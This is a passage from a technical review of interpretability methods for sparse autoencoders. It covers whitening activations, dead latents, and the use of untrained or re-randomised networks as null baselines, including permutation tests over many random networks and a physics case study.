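Whitening activations without an SAE is a useful control for testing whether the SAE's features add anything. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* tried this on its retrieval tasks. Whitened activations matched or beat SAE features on two knowledge-graph tasks, with scores of 0.989 and 0.964, so equalising the variances could account for the SAE's success there. On a third benchmark, MultiFarm, whitened activations had a mean reciprocal rank of only 0.14 to 0.17 (it is 1 when the right answer always comes first). On the other tasks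 the SAE did better than whitening.

Whitening can also prevent dead latents, which never activate on any input. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that centring the activations is usually enough to prevent latents from being dead at the start of training. The exception among the middle layers they tested was Evo1, a genomic model in which 4 of 4,096 principal components hold 99 percent of the variance. Only latents aligned with those few components can rank among the top k. After centring, 73 percent of latents were dead at initialisation and about 58 percent were dead after training. Whitening reduced the share dead at initialisation to zero. They could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tested, so dead latents alone are rarely a reason to whiten language-model activations.

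### Choices in practice

Most implementations divide by √(λ + ε) instead of √λ, where λ is the variance along an axis and ε is a regularising constant. This leaves the axis with variance λ/(λ + ε) instead of 1. An axis with λ = ε ends up with half the intended variance, and one with λ = ε/100 ends up with about 1 percent. A small ε amplifies noise, while a large one leaves most axes in their original proportions. The effect of ε depends on the eigenvalue spectrum, so researchers should report the share of axes with eigenvalues below ε.

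Truncating the lowest-variance components avoids amplifying them, but it also removes any features they contain from the analysis. When FastICA fails to converge, Liu and Han halve the number of components and try again, so the number they keep varies between layers. An SAE whose output will replace activations inside a model should add the dropped components back to that output, as with PC1.

Sarawatula and Klindt estimated the covariance from 20,480 activations in 768 dimensions for Pythia and 32,768 activations in 2,304 dimensions for Gemma. Even if the tokens were independent and Gaussian, the Marchenko–Pastur law implies that the variance of new activations after whitening would range from 0.70 to 1.54 in Pythia and from 0.62 to 1.85 in Gemma, depending on the direction, instead of being 1 in every direction. Correlated tokens widen the range. Collecting more activations takes little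 compute compared with training on 500 million tokens.

**Extreme tokens.** A few tokens with very long activations can distort the mean, and also the covariance, which depends on squared distances. In the vision model DINOv3-B, Simon and colleagues found that 58 percent of latents were dead at initialisation without centring, 92 percent after subtracting the mean, and none after subtracting the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to the data). When massive activations are the main problem, removing only PC1 is a milder alternative to whitening.

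ZCA whitening and other variants differ from the standard formula only by a rotation, so the choice affects any method that scores coordinates one at a time, but not ICA or the kurtosis of a given direction.

The loss and the sparsity rule can each use whitened or original units. A fair comparison between a whitened and a standard SAE matches the number of active latents and reports the error in original units, both in total and excluding PC1. The whitened SAE's decoder directions also need converting back to the original space before cosine comparisons.

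## Testing whether training put the structure there

A feature can outperform every noise baseline even if training did not produce it, because a network with random weights still preserves many statistics of its input text.

The clearest case is the input of an untrained transformer. Each token in the vocabulary has a fixed random vector, so the activations are a finite set of points, a few very common and most rare, rather than a Gaussian cloud. Suppose the vectors have length one in 768 dimensions, and one token makes up 1 percent of the text. The projection onto that token's vector is 1 when the token appears and typically about 0.036 in size otherwise. Its kurtosis is about 77, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. An SAE could give this token its own latent, which would be sparse, easy to describe and useful for reconstruction.

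Later layers add their outputs to the residual stream, so the token's starting vector remains part of the activation. Delisle and Tan measured untrained copies of Pythia-160M and found that the covariance isn't white.

To credit a pattern to training, a researcher needs to repeat the whole analysis on an untrained network of the same architecture. This baseline, the random-weights null, differs from the random dictionaries of Korznikov and colleagues, who kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE.

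### SAEs on random transformers

The largest comparison of this kind comes from Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of each model:

| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
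|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Trained | Gaussian, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Fully re-randomised | Gaussian, with the trained mean and variance | Gaussian, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Step 0 | Values before training | Values before training |
| Noise control | A fresh standard Gaussian vector at every token position | Trained |

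The first of the re-randomised versions also keeps the trained unembedding matrix. The noise control feeds noise into the trained network rather than replacing its activations with noise. The word "dog" therefore gets a different vector each time it appears, and the activations carry no information about the text. Comparing against this control tests whether a result depends on the text, while comparing against the three random networks tests whether it depends on training.

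Heap and colleagues trained each SAE on 100 million tokens of web text, using the TopK rule with 32 active latents and 64 latents per activation dimension. To score interpretability, they sampled 100 latents per SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B describe each one from text that activated it. They then gave the same model new passages with some tokens marked, and had it use the description to judge whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the latent. The score for this test, called fuzzing, is the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

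In Pythia-6.9B, the curves for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. A second test, in which Llama judged whole passages instead of marked tokens, gave similar results. The smallest random networks scored relatively low, but the gap between random and trained networks narrowed as model size increased.

Reconstruction followed the same pattern. Trained and random networks were closer to each other than to the noise control in explained variance and in cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions, and the control was often far worse. This is easy to explain at the input, where the control is exactly isotropic noise. By the A/(1 + A) estimate, a random dictionary with the settings used for Pythia-6.9B would explain only about 11 percent of such noise. For real tokens, an SAE of that size could represent each input embedding exactly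 with its own latent, because it has about 262,000 latents and the vocabulary has roughly 50,000 tokens.

That arithmetic may also explain why random networks score better in larger models. The SAE for Pythia-70M has only 32,768 latents, which is fewer than the number of tokens. But increasing the dictionary size on Pythia-160M from 16 to 128 latents per dimension changed the scores little, so dictionary size is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

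The results also held when Heap and colleagues trained SAEs for Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M on a billion tokens. Auto-interpretability was insensitive to the transformer's training, and on Pythia-1B it also stayed about the same for SAEs with only two latents per dimension and four active latents, although these SAEs reconstructed the activations much less well.

The re-randomised networks resembled the trained network more than the step-0 network did, especially in the total activation of the SAE latents. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because re-randomising preserves the size of the trained weights. "Random weights" can therefore refer to quite different null baselines, and comparing the trained network with only one of them may partly measure the scale of the weights.

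The loss score is meaningless for a random network, which predicts text very badly with or without the SAE's reconstruction and so has no performance to preserve.

### Single-token latents

Trained and random networks differed more clearly in how many tokens activated a latent. For each latent, Heap and colleagues took the examples that activated it most, summed its activation on each vocabulary token t, and divided each sum by the total to get that token's share pₜ. The entropy −Σ pₜ ln pₜ is zero if the latent fires on a single token and grows as its activity spreads over more tokens.

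This entropy rose with depth in trained networks. In random networks it was usually lower and did not rise in the same way. It was high throughout in the noise control, where the latents fired on many tokens with no pattern that a description could capture. High entropy alone is therefore not evidence of an abstract feature. Only the trained network had latents with both high entropy and good descriptions.

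Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) had earlier found a similar difference in *Towards Monosemanticity*, which studied the MLP activations of a one-layer transformer. As a baseline, they shuffled the entries of each trained weight matrix, which keeps the exact distribution of individual weights but destroys their arrangement. Many of the features learned from the shuffled model fired on one token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as LaTeX or code, and the researchers could not find sensible interpretations for them. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone does.

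Critics of the later study blame the scoring method. A language model can easily write and check the description "fires on this token", so a dictionary full of single-token latents gets a high score. The examples from Pythia-6.9B support this. Heap and colleagues print nine randomly chosen latents from the three random networks, and each latent's top three passages all activate it on the same token.

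But the descriptions of these latents often failed to identify the token. One latent fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but Llama described it as responding to people or entities with authority over something. Being easy to describe therefore probably explains only part of the high scores.

The reply is also compatible with the study's conclusion, because Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs have learned something from trained networks. A stricter score would test each description on other occurrences of the same token, some of which activate the latent and some of which don't. If every occurrence activates the latent, it is responding to the token regardless of context.

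Trained networks can also have single-token latents, so these latents don't prove that a network is untrained. Bricken and colleagues found many in their trained model when the dictionary was small, and these split into context-dependent features in larger dictionaries. Comparing entropy between trained and untrained networks therefore requires the same dictionary size for both.

A feature's effects after the layer under study provide further evidence, because dictionary learning uses only that layer's activations. A feature that fires on base64 text, an encoding of data as letters and digits, also made the model more likely to predict a base64 token next. This agreement has to come from the model's later weights, and statistics of the input text alone would not produce it.

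### Why random layers preserve sparsity

Linear layers preserve superposition. If an activation is x = Fa, where the columns of F are feature directions and a is a sparse vector of amounts, then multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WF)a.

A linear layer changes the directions of the features but keeps their sparse coefficients. Nonlinear layers are harder to analyse, so Heap and colleagues tested a random two-layer MLP on artificial data with 512 sparse features in 256 dimensions. As a control, they used Gaussian inputs with the same mean and standard deviation.

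SAEs needed much less activity to reconstruct the sparse inputs than the Gaussian ones. After the random MLP, the difference was small because the outputs from Gaussian inputs had become easier to reconstruct sparsely. A random network may therefore create some apparent sparsity as well as preserve sparsity already in the text. The experiments don't settle which effect matters more in random transformers.

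### Scores that separate trained and random networks

Some scores do distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. *SAEBench* (2025) compares SAEs on the trained and untrained versions of Pythia-1B, and those on the trained model did significantly better on most scores, especially sparse probing and spurious correlation removal. Linear probes on the residual stream itself were 94 percent accurate with the trained model and 84 percent with the untrained one. Training therefore added 10 points of accuracy, much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

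Targeted probe perturbation gave the opposite result, with higher scores for the random model. Shi and colleagues note that the benchmark's developers caution against reading much into this, because the score depends on the accuracy of each model's own probes, and the random model's probes start out much less accurate. A score measured relative to the network being tested can be misleading when used to compare networks.

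*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a clearer separation between trained and random networks for features built from a few raw activation coordinates. The average detection score, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.80 in trained Qwen 3.5-4B and 0.61 with random weights, compared with 0.76 and 0.60 for Gemma 3-4B and 0.84 and 0.68 for Mistral 7B. The paper attributes the random networks' above-chance scores to similarities between input embeddings that persist through random layers. Each model had only one random version, so the variation between random networks is unknown.

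Reproducibility also separates the trained GPT-2 from a random one, since SAE features from the random model don't recur across seeds even when they have good descriptions. In the trained model, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found that a feature recurred in another SAE about 75 percent of the time on average. One possible reason the random model's single-token latents don't recur is that GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and the study's main SAEs had 16,384 latents, so different runs could cover different tokens.

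### A test with many random networks

A single random network can't show how far scores vary by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a test that uses many:

1. **Choose the null network.** Decide which properties of the trained network to keep. Randomising all weights tests for any effect of training, while keeping the trained embeddings tests whether the later layers add something.
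2. **Run the identical pipeline.** Draw B null networks and repeat every step on each, including training a new SAE or probe and choosing the best layer or latent.
3. **Compute the p-value.** With the same score for every network,

   p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the trained score) / (B + 1).

4. **Correct for multiple tests.** Testing many layers, latents or concepts gives more chances of a false positive.

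The formula counts the trained network along with the B random ones, making B + 1 in total. If the trained network were no different from the random ones, its score would be equally likely to take any rank. The smallest possible p-value is 1/20 = 0.05 with 19 random networks and 0.5 with one. Some developers publish a model's initial weights, such as the step-0 version of OLMo 3 7B that *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) analyses, but these provide only one random network, so a test needs additional random draws.

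Correcting for multiple tests can require many more null networks. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so for 12 layers each p-value has to be at most 0.0042, which takes at least 239 null networks. Comparing only each network's best score over all layers takes fewer networks because it is a single test, and 19 null networks are enough to reach 0.05.

The paper applies the procedure to linear probes, with 100 random networks per task. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on random networks. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives random layers. With 100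 networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099, so no layer could have passed a Bonferroni correction for 12 layers.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations on their names. The null kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the later layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variance in location, and passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38 percent. The trained layers explained slightly more than the embeddings, and by the end of the network their score was about 25 null standard deviations above that of the random layers. If the null had also randomised the embeddings, geographic information already in the embeddings would have looked as if it came from the later layers.

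*The Dead Salmons* also suggests random rotations of the activations as a null that takes little compute. They are useful for testing claims about individual coordinates, but not for testing a newly fitted linear probe or SAE, because its weights can be rotated during fitting to compensate, giving the same score.

### Null networks in physics

*PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) shows how much the choice of null matters. The paper tests whether SAE latents and linear probes can recover physical quantities, such as the steepness of a shock wave, from the hidden layers of small networks that learn to solve a physics equation. Each network takes a position x and a time t and returns the solution u. The paper computes the physical quantities from independent solutions, so a match could not come from the network's own output.

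Patil and colleagues found that the natural null, which shuffles a quantity's values across the grid of positions and times, is far too easy to beat. Every quantity they tested beat its shuffled version by more than five standard deviations. The quantities vary smoothly, as do the hidden units of any such network, trained or not, but shuffling destroys the quantities' smoothness. With 4,000 test points, the correlation between a latent and a shuffled quantity is typically only about 0.016, and the best of 512 latents would reach about 0.05, which almost any two smooth functions can exceed.

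The same problem arises in text when a label applies to a whole passage. Shuffling labels between tokens gives neighbouring tokens different labels, so a slowly varying activation can score above the null without representing the label. Shuffling labels between passages avoids this.

Patil and colleagues used 20 null networks for each of their first six equations. Of each 20, five were untrained and 15 were trained on one of the other five equations. They ran the same analysis on every null network, each with its own SAE, and counted a result only if it exceeded the 95th percentile of the null scores. Of 25 quantities, 13 passed this test using the best SAE latent and 16 passed using a linear probe.

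For the heat equation, whose solution is a smooth bump, probes recovered the tested quantities almost perfectly from every network, including the untrained ones. The trained network had solved the equation to within 0.1 percent, so a network can learn its task and still not beat the null. The test was more informative for Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, where the probe explained 85 percent of the variance in shock steepness in trained networks, against a null threshold of 43 percent.

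They then fixed five predictions in advance and tested them on three new equations, using 23 null networks for each equation. All five predictions held. The table gives the fraction of variance in individual terms of each equation that a probe on the last hidden layer explained. Advection terms describe transport by a flow, and diffusion terms describe spreading.

| Equation | Term | Trained networks | Null, 95th percentile |
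|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers, new starting condition | Advection | 0.993 | 0.558 |
| Burgers, new starting condition | Diffusion | 0.991 | 0.149 |
| Modified Burgers | Advection | 0.996 | 0.819 |
| Modified Burgers | Diffusion | 0.988 | 0.616 |
| Advection–diffusion | Advection | 0.999 | 0.763 |
| Advection–diffusion | Diffusion | 0.998 | 0.224 |

The diffusion results are the stronger evidence, because a simple polynomial in x, t and the network's output already explained 81 to 96 percent of the variance in the advection terms but only 36 to 70 percent in the diffusion terms. As a negative control, Patil and colleagues had also predicted that the solution's size would not beat the null by the required margin, and it did not.

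The 95th-percentile threshold is slightly looser than it appears. With 20 null networks, a score can exceed it while one null score is still higher, which gives p = 2/21, or about 0.10. The 15 trained null networks also come from only five equations, so they are not fully independent. Both points matter for the borderline cases among the first 25 quantities, but not for the large gaps in the table.

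Including networks trained on other equations makes the null more specific. If a trained network beats only untrained ones, training of any kind could be enough to explain the result. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which uses small language models to predict brain responses, makes a similar distinction. It uses random-weight models to measure what training adds beyond the architecture, the tokenizer and the fitted readout. To test the effect of content, it compares models trained by the same procedure on either stories or code.

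### Differences in covariance

A random network also has a different covariance from a trained one, so the two can score differently even if their features are equally sparse and interpretable. In Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component explained 93 percent of the variance in the middle layer after training and at most 5 percent before training.

A difference in PC1's share of the variance can strongly affect explained variance. Suppose PC1 holds 93 percent of the variance in the trained network and 5 percent in the random one, and an SAE reconstructs PC1 perfectly in both but leaves 30 percent of the remaining variance unexplained. Its explained variance is then 97.9 percent in the trained network and 71.5 percent in the random one, even though it does equally well outside PC1. If explained variance were equal instead, the SAE on the trained network would be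 much worse outside PC1. The similar reconstruction scores that Heap and colleagues found could therefore hide a difference in how well the SAEs reconstruct everything except PC1.

The direction of the change isn't predictable either. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-I* (2026) followed a vision transformer over 100 epochs and found that the effective number of dimensions rose in nearly all layers. Li and colleagues found that in the OLMo and Pythia language models it fell, rose and fell again, in the same pattern at different depths. Researchers should therefore report the spectra of both networks alongside the scores.

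Networks trained on other tasks may provide a closer match. In the physics study, the effective number of dimensions in the last hidden layer was between 2.7 and 5.5 for all 12 equations, including those the networks failed to solve. Large differences in spectrum are therefore unlikely to explain why one trained network beat another in that study, though the untrained networks may fall outside this range.

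A more direct solution is to give the random network's activations the trained network's covariance. Use the subscript r for the random network and t for the trained one. Whitening the random activations and then applying the trained covariance gives

z = μₜ + Eₜ Dₜ^(1/2) Dᵣ^(−1/2) Eᵣᵀ (xᵣ − μᵣ).

The random network's transformed activations, z, have the same mean and covariance as the trained activations but keep the random network's sparse and clustered structure, up to a linear map. If an SAE on the trained activations still scores higher than one on z, the covariance alone can't explain the gap. Another option is to whiten both networks' activations before training the SAEs. With either method, both sets of activations should exclude tokens with massive activations, because matching the covariance doesn't match how much vector lengths vary between tokens.
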